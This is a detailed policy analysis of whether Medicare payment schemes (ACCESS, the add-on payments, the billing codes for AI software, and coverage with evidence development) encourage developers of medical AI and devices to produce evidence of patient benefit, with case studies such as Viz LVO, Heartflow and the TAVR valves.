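The FDA has linked its own pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), to ACCESS. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the manufacturer of a digital health device that would normally need FDA authorisation can ask the agency not to enforce that requirement while ACCESS organisations use the device. In return, the manufacturer discusses with the FDA a plan to limit risks to patients and to collect and report data on the device's performance. As part of a fuller consent than usual, patients must be told that the device is in a pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data. The manufacturer may later use the data to support an application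 for authorisation.

TEMPO relaxes the rule that seems to have done most to produce the trial of IDx-DR. A manufacturer in the pilot can earn money before it has shown the FDA what it would ordinarily have to show. But it must collect data, which the makers of most authorised devices don't have to do, and it still needs authorisation to sell the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS. Much of the reward for good evidence therefore remains.

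Data from ordinary use cover only patients who had the device, so they can reveal malfunctions and injuries but can't show what would have happened without it. The FDA and a manufacturer could agree to collect more than ACCESS requires, including data on a comparison group. If they don't, TEMPO will supply better evidence of safety than of benefit.

### "Better than today"

In its November 2026 roadmap, CMS extends this thinking to clinical AI in general. Bettelheim reports that, besides outcome payments, the agency proposes starting with lower-risk uses and allowing software more autonomy as evidence supports it. It also envisages working with states to test new payment methods in Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes.

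The "better than today" standard rests on a sound idea, since patients choose between the software and the care they can actually get, which may be none. PHTI likewise wants payers to judge AI against real practice rather than an ideal. Like clinical utility, the standard depends on the surrounding care, so the same eye algorithm could pass in one town and fail in another.

Paying for results requires knowing how the same patients would have fared otherwise, which national averages can't show. PHTI notes that fewer than one in four American adults with high blood pressure have it under control. An ACCESS organisation that reported success with half its patients would seem to have doubled the national rate. But its patients would have volunteered, and some would have counted as successes because their pressure fell 15 points, even though it was still too high. Officials are also wary of asking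 for too much data. At an industry event in September, one said the government wanted only the reporting needed to make sure that the technology works and causes no harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. Data from a control group is the most essential part of that reporting.

### What ACCESS has shown so far

ACCESS has no published outcome results yet. The first patients will not complete a year until July 2027, although organisations may submit some final scores for pain and depression from January.

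Payment for results is expanding faster than the evidence supports. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that CMS will add chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco that year. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) told pharmacists that CMS was writing to Medicare patients about the model in November. Insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt a similar structure by 2028. Earlier schemes that tied payment to quality or cost give little reason for confidence. In *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, Barr (2026) calls their results mixed and blames this largely on providers' lack of the systems they need to measure and manage outcomes.

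By law, CMS can make ACCESS permanent only if the model improves care without raising spending, or cuts spending without harming care, and CMS's actuaries certify the finding. The control group should give the actuaries a credible estimate of the effect on spending. CMS could also test whether the targets are meaningful by checking whether patients at organisations that earn full payment improve more, relative to their controls, than patients at organisations that don't. If they do not, the targets are mostly rewarding organisations for their choice of patients.

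ACCESS could pass all of this and still add little knowledge about particular AI products. Evidence that paying for results leads to better testing would require organisations to compare programs, publish the comparisons and drop the programs that fail. Researchers could count such comparisons among ACCESS organisations and among similar companies outside the model. For TEMPO, they could check whether manufacturers leave the pilot with controlled evidence of benefit or only with records of use.

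## Whether the first AI billing codes and add-on payments rewarded better testing

ACCESS will not report results until 2027, but some of Medicare's other payments for AI are old enough to judge. Apart from the CAD fee, these payments began in 2018, when Medicare first let hospital outpatient departments bill for software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries. If these payments rewarded better testing, paid products should have stronger evidence than unpaid ones, and developers should have gathered some of that evidence because of the money.

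### Few authorised devices have trials behind them

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found a registered trial for 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5 percent. Twelve had posted results and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or loss of function. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Twenty-five of the 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer, and companies sponsored 32 of them.

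The true figures are probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked trials to devices mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries, which are written at authorisation and so can't include trials that started later. Such a search can easily miss trials that universities or hospitals run on a product already on sale, such as the Swedish trial of Transpara. The researchers also acknowledge that companies may have done studies without disclosing them.

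A 2025 survey with a looser standard found more testing, though little of it was rigorous. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, which summarises the results, 24 percent had no clinical performance study. Of the studies, 8 percent were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 2 percent were randomised. A clinical performance study can consist of running software on stored scans, so much of this work was technical validation.

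Eric Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, found that developers had tested 126 of 130 devices only on data they already had. The number of authorised devices has since grown about tenfold, and by the strictest count the share with a prospective trial is still around 3 percent.

Missing clinical evidence seems to be associated with later recalls. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a finding that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. That research covered 950 devices, of which 6 percent were recalled, and almost half of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Companies also recall devices for labelling errors and software faults that a clinical study would not have caught, so a missing study may partly be a sign of a less careful company.

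Abulibdeh and colleagues blame payers, among others, arguing that insurers reward authorisation itself by covering authorised devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes. That describes CAD well, but it fits most of the 1,357 devices poorly because few of them earn a separate fee, judging by Lobig and colleagues' count. For devices without a separate fee, the lack of any reward for evidence may matter more than rewards for authorisation.

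### Which products doctors bill for

None of these surveys separates devices that payers pay for from the rest, so they can't show whether paid products are better tested. Insurance claims at least show which products are paid for.

Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes that cover AI. Only two uses had more than 10,000 claims. Software that assesses coronary artery disease had about 67,000, and software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease had about 15,000. Claims were concentrated in richer areas, more urban areas and areas with academic medical centres.

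The main products for both uses had unusually good evidence by the standards of AI products. IDx-DR, the main eye product, was tested in a primary care trial, and Heartflow's coronary product was tested in several studies of patients. But doctors may have billed for them more often simply because they were among the few with an established price. The claims also leave out most AI software, because hospitals buy it out of their general budgets.

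The census also hints at a link between payment and testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for 9.5 percent of cardiovascular devices and 0.3 percent of radiology devices, and one of the two permanent AI codes at the end of 2024 was for heart software. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI for the heart's arteries, reports that only 3.2 percent of authorised AI devices had support from high-quality clinical trials. But heart specialists have a long tradition of large trials and would probably have expected more evidence than radiologists even if no insurer had paid, so individual products provide better evidence about payment than comparisons between specialties.

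### Two routes to the hospital add-on payment

Medicare's add-on payment for inpatient care offers the clearest contrast because for several years it had one route that required proof of benefit and another that did not.

The traditional route applies all the usual tests for the add-on, including substantial clinical improvement. According to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a product can show this improvement by treating patients who have no other option, by detecting a condition earlier if there is evidence that this changes the patient's care, or by reducing deaths, complications, later procedures or time in hospital. CMS accepts unpublished studies, case studies and even letters from medical associations, and says it does not strictly require a direct comparison with existing care, so a product can meet the standard with much weaker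 evidence than a randomised trial.

It can still exclude products. For fiscal 2027, CMS repeated that it needed data and rejected a schizophrenia drug whose supporters had sent in anecdotes about patients who did better on it.

Under the alternative route, open to devices since fiscal 2021, applicants did not have to show CMS that a device was an improvement if the FDA had authorised it and labelled it a breakthrough device. The FDA gives that label to products that could diagnose or treat a life-threatening or severely disabling condition more effectively. It can do so early in development, when the evidence only has to suggest that the product will work.

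| Fiscal 2027 applications | Traditional route | Alternative route |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 15 | 32 |
| Ineligible or withdrawn | 8 | 15 |
| Approved | 3 | 16 |
| Denied | 4 | 1 |

CMS denied only one application on the alternative route, and it did so because the FDA had not authorised the device by the deadline. CMS did not have to decide whether any of the 17 devices on that route helped patients.

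On the traditional route, CMS approved only two antibody drugs and a gene therapy. The only software it ruled on there was Command Center, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. CMS rejected it because it was essentially the same as a version on sale since 2017, so the agency did not have to resolve its doubts about the benefit. On the alternative route, CMS approved a sepsis alert, a program that sorts CT scans and a monitor that uses machine learning to detect delirium, among others. The developers of an AI model that reads heart tracings and another that warns of cardiac arrest withdrew or missed the FDA deadline.

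More developers chose the route without the test, and software makers chose it almost exclusively. That alone doesn't prove their products were worse. A company with excellent evidence would also take the cheaper route, because proving an improvement would not earn it a larger payment.

### Viz LVO

The first AI software to receive the add-on payment, Viz LVO from the American company Viz.ai, went through the traditional route. It examines CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for signs that a clot has blocked a large artery, and alerts a stroke specialist by phone if it finds any. The specialist can then decide sooner whether to remove the clot, which works better the earlier it is done.

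The FDA authorised the software in February 2018 through the De Novo route. Its sensitivity was about 88 percent and its specificity about 90 percent on 300 stored scans. The company also showed that the software alerted a specialist in about seven minutes on average, compared with about 59 minutes under ordinary care.

In 2020 CMS accepted faster notification as a substantial clinical improvement. From that October, hospitals could claim up to $1,040 a case, which was 65 percent of the estimated $1,600 cost. An annual subscription from the software's maker cost hospitals about $25,000, so roughly 24 full payments would have covered it. The size and duration of the payment did not depend on further results.

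The strongest later evidence on stroke alerts came from *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a trial at four Houston-area hospitals of software that detects blocked arteries and alerts doctors by phone. The hospitals switched the software on at different times, in random order, between January 2021 and February 2022. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, treatment began 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival when the software was on, but patients did not leave hospital any earlier.

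The time saved was much less than the 52 minutes in Viz.ai's notification figures. At a large stroke centre, a specialist may already be looking at the scan when the alert arrives, so an earlier alert does not speed up treatment by the same amount. Hospitals that have to transfer patients elsewhere may gain more, but the Houston trial excluded transferred patients.

The trial could not show whether fewer patients were left disabled. The odds of being able to live independently after 90 days were 1.3 times as high with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. In *Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke*, Saver and colleagues (2016) pooled earlier trials of clot removal and estimated that restoring blood flow 15 minutes sooner would leave about 25 more patients in every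 1,000 able to live independently. At that rate, restoring it 11 minutes sooner would help about 19 in 1,000. A trial would need more than 20,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting so small a difference.

CMS was reasonable to accept speed as proof of benefit, since there is good evidence that faster treatment reduces disability. It would have been better, though, to require evidence that treatment itself started sooner, which the Houston researchers obtained from 243 patients. Requiring proof of reduced disability would probably have kept the software off the payment list indefinitely.

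Viz LVO's add-on payment has since ended. The software was not among the 54 technologies that had one in fiscal 2026, and hospitals that keep it now pay for it out of ordinary income. Viz.ai says that well over a thousand American hospitals use its software. If hospitals had wanted the software only for the add-on payment, many would have cancelled their subscriptions when the payment ended.

The add-on probably helped the company sell to its first customers, but it is hard to credit the payment with the Houston trial, which hospitals and academic researchers ran and CMS had not asked for. At most, the payment made the software common enough for researchers to study.

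### Software that did not have to show a benefit

Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage flags urgent findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis so that radiologists can read those scans first. The FDA authorised this version in January 2026, and CMS approved an add-on payment of up to $137.53 a case for fiscal 2027. According to the summary *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2026), that maximum is 65 percent of the average cost, so the average is about $212.

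Aidoc wrote to CMS to support the software's clinical value, but the agency did not need to judge that claim because the software had breakthrough status. A payer would want evidence similar to that for Viz LVO. Researchers could measure whether patients with a burst appendix or internal bleeding reach surgery sooner, and whether patients whose scans are not flagged wait longer because flagged scans move ahead of theirs in the queue.

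CMS based the payment on cost per patient, which it worked out from the developer's prices and its assumptions about use. Subscription software costs less per patient when a hospital uses it on more patients. A program that costs a hospital $25,000 a year works out to $250 per patient if the hospital uses it on 100 patients and $25 if it uses it on 1,000. The calculation includes no measure of how well the software works.

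The Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device estimates which hospital patients have sepsis or will develop it within four days. Some people who wrote to CMS raised concerns about its performance, while others thought hospitals should treat it as an ordinary running cost. CMS replied that devices on the alternative route did not have to show an improvement over existing methods, and it approved an add-on payment of up to $61.84 a case.

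An earlier sepsis program gave good reason to ask how well such programs perform. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of the program, which was built by the medical records company Epic and used at more than half of American hospitals. The study found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients.

Bayesian Health's product has better evidence than the payment route required. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied the Johns Hopkins University system that the product is based on, using data from five hospitals. Patients whose doctors responded to an alert within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than patients whose doctors took longer. The study was prospective but not randomised, and doctors may have responded faster to patients who were easier to help, or more slowly on overstretched wards where care was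 worse in other ways. CMS could have judged whether that evidence was enough, but under the alternative route it had no reason to, and the company got the same kind of payment it would have got without the study.

### Why Medicare is closing the easier route

In July 2026 CMS decided to repeal the alternative route for applications from fiscal 2028 onwards, and it made the same change to a temporary outpatient payment for new devices. The agency said patients and taxpayers were better served if every product receiving extra money had shown a substantial improvement. In HFMA's paraphrase, it also suggested that the alternative route "may have unintentionally reduced a manufacturer's incentive" to produce data on Medicare patients' outcomes.

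The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, supported the repeal. Another supporter sent data showing that breakthrough status followed by FDA authorisation did not guarantee a substantial improvement.

Device makers and others replied that the route helped companies through the period after authorisation, before ordinary payment rates reflect new costs. They said CMS's standard for improvement was too high and that the agency was in effect making coverage decisions. CMS answered that the standard applied only to extra payment, and that proving superiority gets harder as existing care improves.

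Opponents' best point was that CMS had produced no data showing that the alternative route had led to worse products, worse outcomes or less testing. The agency's claim about incentives fits the eye company's arithmetic, but CMS did not show how many trials companies had skipped. A requirement with a small reward might not produce many trials either.

The add-on payments are small for most software. Suppose an outcome trial of a program like BriefCase cost $10 million. Even if hospitals passed the whole add-on payment to the developer, it would take about 73,000 paid cases to cover the trial. It would take about 9,600 cases at the Viz LVO rate and about 162,000 at the rate for the sepsis alert. Most developers would also count on sales outside Medicare, and a cheaper study of treatment times might satisfy CMS. But for low-priced software, the repeal may mainly lead companies to stop applying.

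CMS made an exception for products already in development. A device that had breakthrough status by 30 September 2026 can use the old route through fiscal 2029 if the FDA authorises it by 1 May 2028.

### Heartflow's trials before and after payment

Heartflow's record covers the longest period. Its first product uses a CT scan of the heart to estimate how much a narrowed artery reduces blood flow. Doctors otherwise measure this by threading a wire into the artery, a procedure that often finds nothing needing treatment. The FDA authorised the software in November 2014 through the De Novo route.

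By then the company had compared its estimates with wire measurements in three patient studies. One of these, DeFACTO, had 252 participants and missed its accuracy target, but a later study of an improved version of the software did better. The company then looked beyond accuracy in PLATFORM, which followed 584 patients at European hospitals. The hospitals first enrolled patients who received usual care, then patients whose doctors could use the software. Among patients whose doctors had planned an invasive test, 73 percent of the usual-care group had one that found no serious blockage, compared with 12 percent of the software group. Because the study was not randomised, differences between the groups could explain some of that gap.

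Medicare began paying hospitals $1,450.50 for each analysis in January 2018, after all of these studies, and later cut the rate to $950.50. The outpatient route Heartflow used did not require companies to show a substantial clinical improvement, so Heartflow had done more than Medicare required for payment. It also needed to persuade private insurers, heart specialists and England's NICE, which recommended the software in 2017.

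Two large randomised trials followed, both funded by Heartflow. FORECAST assigned 1,400 British patients with chest pain to usual care or to CT scans with the software where doctors needed it. In the software group, 19 percent of patients had an invasive test, compared with 25 percent under usual care, but their care cost about the same and they had no less chest pain and no fewer heart attacks or other serious events.

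PRECISE enrolled 2,103 patients, mostly in North America. Under the new strategy, low-risk patients could put off testing and others had a CT scan, with the software used on selected scans. Within a year, 4.2 percent of patients in the new-strategy group had died, had a heart attack or had an invasive test that found no serious blockage, compared with 11.3 percent under usual care. Almost all of the difference was in those invasive tests. Deaths or heart attacks numbered 18 with the new strategy and 12 under usual care, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial could not separate the software's effect from that of the CT scans or of postponing tests.

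Heartflow's history fits the case for paying early better than any other AI product's does. Medicare paid first, and the company then paid for two randomised trials that Medicare had not required. But one of them, FORECAST, started enrolling at about the time the first fee took effect, so Heartflow must have planned and funded it earlier. Investors may have paid because they expected fees, or because they expected doctors to want proof. Neither trial affected the fee much. Medicare kept the fee even though the test did not save money in FORECAST, and cut it from $1,450.50 because of data on hospitals' costs.

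Heartflow's newer product, its plaque software, shares a billing code and a Medicare rate with its competitors. The 2026 rate is $950.50, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). The evidence for plaque software mostly concerns its accuracy, and doctors do not yet know whether treating patients according to its measurements prevents heart attacks.

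The shared price is hard to defend on accuracy alone. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* found only weak evidence that different companies' programs agree with each other, and noted that FDA clearance does not show that two devices give comparable results. If one company analyzes a patient's scan this year and a competitor analyzes a new scan next year, an apparent increase in plaque could reflect only the change of software, yet Medicare would have paid the full price twice. A head-to-head study on the same scans would be cheap, but a company that expects to lose would have no reason to take part, and winning would not earn a higher fee.

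Heartflow's competitor Cleerly has announced TRANSFORM, a randomised trial that aims to enrol about 7,500 people and test whether care guided by plaque measurements prevents heart attacks and similar events. Cleerly committed to the trial before the permanent code took effect. The company may expect a good result to persuade more doctors to order the test, even though every competitor could cite it.

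### Prices for "Software as a Medical Service"

Medicare's newest payment category, Software as a Medical Service, could have tied prices to evidence. CMS completed its 2027 outpatient rule in early November 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*) and recognised the software as a separate category that month.

Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a consultant's blog, counted 36 billing codes in the category CMS proposed in July. CMS planned to move 21 of them from the ordinary groups for hospital services to "new technology" groups, with prices close to what each earned in 2026. According to ACR, software already in a new technology group would stay there, and CMS would not use the latest claims to reset its price. Each service would also have a payment label identifying it as software, so CMS could later treat the whole category differently.

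These prices don't depend on evidence. They carry over the 2026 rates, which came from hospitals' reported costs, developers' estimates or earlier decisions about what a service resembled. Discoveries in Health Policy called the arrangement a "structured holding pen", and CMS described 2027 as a transitional year.

The new category therefore offers a developer deciding whether to start a trial in 2027 stable rates but no reward for running it. AdvaMed had argued that swings in price discourage buyers, and frozen rates address that complaint. When CMS settles on a permanent method, it could do more, for example by paying more for software with evidence that it changes patients' treatment. A separate category makes that easier because CMS could change the rules for software without changing the rates for scans and procedures.

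### Separating selection from cause

The best-known products covered by these payments, IDx-DR, Viz LVO and Heartflow's blood-flow software, had more evidence than most authorised AI devices. Payment could have caused that, but so could several other factors.

Payers may have picked products that were already well tested. The clearest example is Viz LVO's add-on payment, which CMS approved after examining the evidence. This selection helps patients even if it leads to no new trials, because it steers money towards better products.

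The FDA also contributed to the link between payment and evidence. All three products entered the market through the De Novo route, where the agency tends to ask for more evidence. A new type of product can also more easily get its own billing code or qualify as new for an add-on payment. Products that receive these payments would therefore tend to have more evidence even if no developer had run a trial to get paid.

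The prospect of payment can also encourage testing years before a fee begins, as it may have done at IDx. Comparing a company's trials before and after its fee begins would miss this effect, because the trials that the fee encouraged would have come before it.

The repeal of the alternative route allows a better comparison. Breakthrough devices that received the label before October 2026 can still get the add-on without showing an improvement, but devices that receive it later cannot. Researchers could follow both groups for the same length of time and count how many devices in each started a trial that measured patients' treatment or health against a comparison group.

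Companies knew from the spring of 2026 that CMS might close the route, so some probably hurried to get the label in time. Using devices labelled in the year before the proposal as the earlier group would avoid most of that problem. Other changes, including CMS's RAPID proposal for faster coverage of breakthrough devices, could also affect testing over the same years. Breakthrough devices for doctors' offices could serve as a check, because the add-on never applied to them. If trials increased among hospital devices but not office devices, the payment rule would be the likely reason.

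The study would need a few years of data. To detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent in the share of devices with such a trial, researchers would need about 80 hospital devices in each group. In fiscal 2027 only 22 breakthrough devices reached CMS's proposed decisions, and few of those were software. The FDA also keeps a device's breakthrough label confidential until it authorises the device, so researchers working from public records would miss products that companies abandoned before then. The FDA and CMS could supply the full list without naming the companies.

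That list matters because developers could respond to the repeal by running trials, selling without the add-on or dropping the product. If companies with untested products simply gave up, trials would become more common among the authorised devices even though nobody had done any extra testing.

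## Whether payment on condition of later evidence brings the evidence

An add-on payment rewards the evidence a company has on the day it applies. Under coverage with evidence development (CED), Medicare pays for a promising product while someone gathers the missing evidence. If this works, patients get the product early and Medicare still finds out whether it helps. The arrangement fails if the developer can miss the deadline and keep its income. Medicare has used CED since 2005, which is long enough to check how often the evidence was produced.

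### How Medicare's version works

A CED decision begins as an ordinary national coverage review. CMS's staff conclude that a product will probably help Medicare patients, but that the proof falls short of "reasonable and necessary", so Medicare normally could not pay. CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024) explains that the agency can then use a separate clause of the Medicare law, which allows payment for whatever is necessary to carry out certain federal research. That research comes under the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which studies how well medical care works and reviews every CED decision. The Alliance for Aging Research, a patient advocacy group that opposes the policy, calls this use of the clause "extralegal" in *Facade of Evidence* (2023).

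The decision lists the questions CMS wants answered, but a manufacturer, medical society or university has to volunteer to run the study, and CMS and AHRQ approve its plan. Under the 2024 standards, the plan needs a schedule of milestones, participants who resemble Medicare patients, an outcome that matters to patients, and a threshold for success fixed in advance. Sponsors who leave out a comparison group have to justify it. They must make results public within 12 months of finishing the study.

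The study can be a randomised trial, an analysis of insurance claims or a registry, which is a database where hospitals enter details of every patient they treat. Medicare pays for the product and the care around it, but the sponsor has to fund the research. For heart devices, hospitals typically pay to take part in a registry and employ staff to enter the data.

Coverage under CED ends only when CMS reopens its decision. CMS can then cover the product without conditions, or revoke the national decision and leave coverage decisions to its regional contractors. Anyone may ask for a review. The 2024 guidance, which does not bind CMS, says CED should not last indefinitely but sets no date on which payment stops.

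The policy is therefore strict at the start and lax afterwards. A product with no approved study gets no payment, but once CMS has approved a study, payment can continue as long as the agency does not revisit the decision.

### What two decades of CED produced

Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, found 27 CED decisions between 2005 and 2022, of which CMS had ended only six. In four cases, it dropped the study requirement after 4 to 12 years and kept paying. These covered neck-artery stents, implanted defibrillators, MRI scans for patients with heart implants, and blood-derived treatments for chronic wounds. It revoked the national decisions on artificial hearts after 13 years and on home oxygen for cluster headaches after 10. It has since revoked the one on amyloid brain scans, bringing the number ended to seven. CMS itself counts three topics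 that reached unconditional national coverage, one fewer than the paper found.

Most decisions did lead to some research. Zeitler and colleagues found at least one approved study for 23 of the 27 decisions, and some public results for 20. By CMS's count, only 42 of more than 120 approved studies have generated evidence, on 14 topics.

*Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) examines each of the 116 studies that CMS had approved by July 2023. Sponsors had completed 32 and abandoned 14, and the status of another 16 was unknown. About half of the 116 had reported results. Even among the completed studies, a third had produced no journal article. The 556 published articles were widely cited, and clinical guidelines drew on 44 percent of those from registries. Janda and colleagues note that some of this research might have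 happened without the program.

Heart medicine produced 82 percent of the articles. Zeitler and colleagues suggest this is because a CED study needs a champion. Implanted defibrillators had a few manufacturers with a large market to win and specialists who wanted the answer. Researchers who used the resulting registry found that more than a fifth of its patients did not meet the evidence-based criteria for the implant, which no company had a commercial reason to find out. But entering the data was so much work that hospitals began leaving the registry once CMS stopped requiring participation in 2018.

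Oxygen for cluster headaches is cheap, no company stood to earn much from proving that it worked, and many doctors already thought it did. Nobody proposed a study in ten years, so Medicare patients went without coverage all that time and the coverage requirement produced no evidence.

### A lung operation and a trial with teeth

The clearest success came before CED had its name. In the early 1990s surgeons revived an operation for severe emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue. They cut away the worst parts of the lung so that the rest could work better. Medicare paid for it as ordinary lung surgery. Officials who checked the claims found that more than a fifth of the patients had died within a year. Many had been gravely ill before the operation, so nobody could tell whether the surgery had killed them.

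Medicare stopped paying for the operation around the start of 1996, then agreed to cover it only for patients in a randomised trial, the National Emphysema Treatment Trial. The federal National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for the research, and Medicare paid for the care. Some surgeons thought it unethical to assign patients to a group that would not have the operation. Critics called the arrangement coercive, since Medicare patients who wanted surgery had to join the trial or pay for the operation themselves.

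The trial randomised 1,218 patients. In 2001 its safety monitors found that 16 percent of the patients with the weakest lungs died within 30 days of surgery, compared with none of the similar patients on medical treatment, and the trial stopped enrolling such patients. The final results, in 2003, showed the same overall death rate with and without surgery. But patients whose disease was mainly in the upper lungs and who could exercise very little died about half as often if they had the operation.

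Medicare then covered the operation for groups who seemed to benefit and excluded those it harmed. This was narrower than before 1996, when Medicare paid for almost anyone a surgeon chose. Demand also turned out to be small, with only a few hundred claims in the first two years.

### Brain scans for amyloid

Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and a type of scan can detect it in a living patient. The scans were accurate, but in 2013 CMS decided that nobody had shown they helped patients, so it agreed to pay for one scan per person, and only within an approved study.

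The main study, IDEAS, began enrolling in 2016 and recruited more than 18,000 people with memory problems of uncertain cause. The Alzheimer's Association, the American College of Radiology and companies that make the tracers used in the scans paid for the research. Doctors wrote down a care plan before the scan and, about three months later, recorded what they had done. The study's target was a change in care for 30 percent of patients, and care changed for about 60 percent.

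That figure measures influence on doctors, not whether patients' health improved. There was also no comparison group, and a doctor's plans for a patient often change over three months even without a scan. The second part of IDEAS was stricter, comparing participants with similar Medicare patients who had not had a scan. Researchers hoped to find at least 10 percent fewer people admitted to hospital over the next year. The reduction was about 4.5 percent, which could have been due to chance.

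In October 2023, CMS ended the national decision, including its limit of one scan per person, and left coverage to its contractors. New drugs that remove amyloid had just reached the market, and doctors needed the scans to choose patients for them. So access widened after a study that had missed its goal on health outcomes, mostly for a reason the study had not examined. USC Schaeffer Center's *How Medicare's Evidence Requirements Create Barriers to Equitable Healthcare Access* calls this decision a complete withdrawal of national coverage, which is formally correct but misleading about what happened to patients.

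### Heart valves

Transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR) puts a new valve into the heart through a catheter, without open-heart surgery. CMS began covering it under CED in 2012 and revised the terms in 2019, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR*. Hospitals had to perform a minimum number of procedures and enter every patient in a national registry.

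By 2019 the registry held records of about 276,000 patients. The share who died within 30 days had fallen from 7.2 to 2.5 percent, partly because doctors had started treating healthier people. The FDA also used registry data in 2013 to approve other routes for inserting the valve. But a registry of people who had the procedure cannot show how they would have fared with surgery. Manufacturers answered that question in randomised trials, which they needed anyway because the FDA approved the valves for one risk group at a time.

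In June 2026 CMS proposed to end CED for patients with symptoms and to cover patients without symptoms only in an approved study (Kelly, *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR*, 2026). The proposal did not explicitly require hospitals to stay in the registry (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination*, 2026). ACC, SCAI and STS (2026), three societies of heart specialists and surgeons, defended the registry in their reply to CMS, and two of them run it. In January the Alliance for Aging Research had asked CMS to drop CED and cover every use the FDA had approved (*Public Comment on Proposed National Coverage Determination for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, 2026).

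The final decision came in September and extended coverage to patients without symptoms. Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026) attributes the change to a randomised trial of 901 such patients, funded by the manufacturer Edwards Lifesciences. Over nearly four years, 27 percent of patients who had prompt valve replacement died, had a stroke or went into hospital unexpectedly with heart trouble, compared with 45 percent of those whom doctors monitored. Most of the difference was in hospital stays, and death rates were similar. Most of the monitored patients also had a new valve within a few years, so the trial compared early with later treatment.

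CED gave Medicare a detailed record of how hospitals used the valves, and the FDA's demands produced the comparisons. Medicare kept the condition for patients with symptoms long after randomised trials had settled whether the valves helped them.

### Why no AI product has come under CED

None of the 27 decisions covers AI software, and neither do the ones CMS issued between 2022 and 2025, which mostly concern devices for the heart and blood vessels. CED is only available through a national decision, and CMS has made about eight of those a year. CED also works by attaching conditions to a payment, and when a hospital buys software out of a bundled payment, Medicare has no separate payment to attach them to.

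Software with its own fee would suit CED better than most implants. If Medicare had covered the eye algorithm this way, billing code 92229 would have identified every patient who had the examination, and later claims would have shown who saw a specialist and who had treatment. Researchers could have compared these patients with patients at clinics that had not yet installed the software, without any extra data entry.

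### Faster coverage for breakthrough devices

Since 2021 CMS has tried to speed up coverage of devices with the FDA's breakthrough label, which AI products can get. Its first attempt, a rule published in January 2021, dropped the evidence condition and would have given such devices four years of national coverage from the day of FDA authorisation. CMS repealed the rule that November, before it took effect (CMS, *Medicare Program; Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies*, 2024). The agency still refuses automatic coverage because, according to ACR (2024), without evidence from Medicare patients it cannot tell whether a device exposes them to additional risks.

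The eye company would have skipped its trial under that rule, because after four years of guaranteed payment, a $10 million trial could have protected only the fifth year's $8 million.

The second attempt, Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies (TCET), began in August 2024 and relied on CED. CMS would review a device's evidence before FDA authorisation, tell the manufacturer what was missing and agree on studies to fill the gaps. It aimed to finish the coverage decision within six months of authorisation. The scheme had room for five devices a year, though CMS expected about eight nominations. Some commenters wanted CMS held to its timetable, but the agency answered that penalties for missed deadlines, whether its own or a manufacturer's, would not be helpful.

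CMS stopped taking new candidates for TCET in April 2026, when it announced RAPID. Under RAPID, the FDA, CMS and the manufacturer agree on outcomes before the main trial, so most of the bargaining over evidence happens while the manufacturer can still change the trial's design. CED is still available for any remaining gaps in the evidence, which CMS expects mostly in higher-risk devices. CMS says it would try to combine any CED study with the follow-up studies the FDA requires. Coverage could start once CMS had approved the CED study.

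RAPID has some weaknesses as a source of evidence. A manufacturer may withdraw at any time before CMS publishes a proposed decision, and ACR lists insufficient data among the accepted reasons. A company with a disappointing trial could therefore leave and ask the regional contractors for coverage, so a bad result would hurt it less than it should. CMS also plans to put RAPID devices ahead of other national reviews if it lacks staff for all of them, which could delay the reviews needed to end existing CED requirements. CMS already keeps a waiting list, and *Medicare National Coverage Determinations* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, documents a request that CMS postponed.

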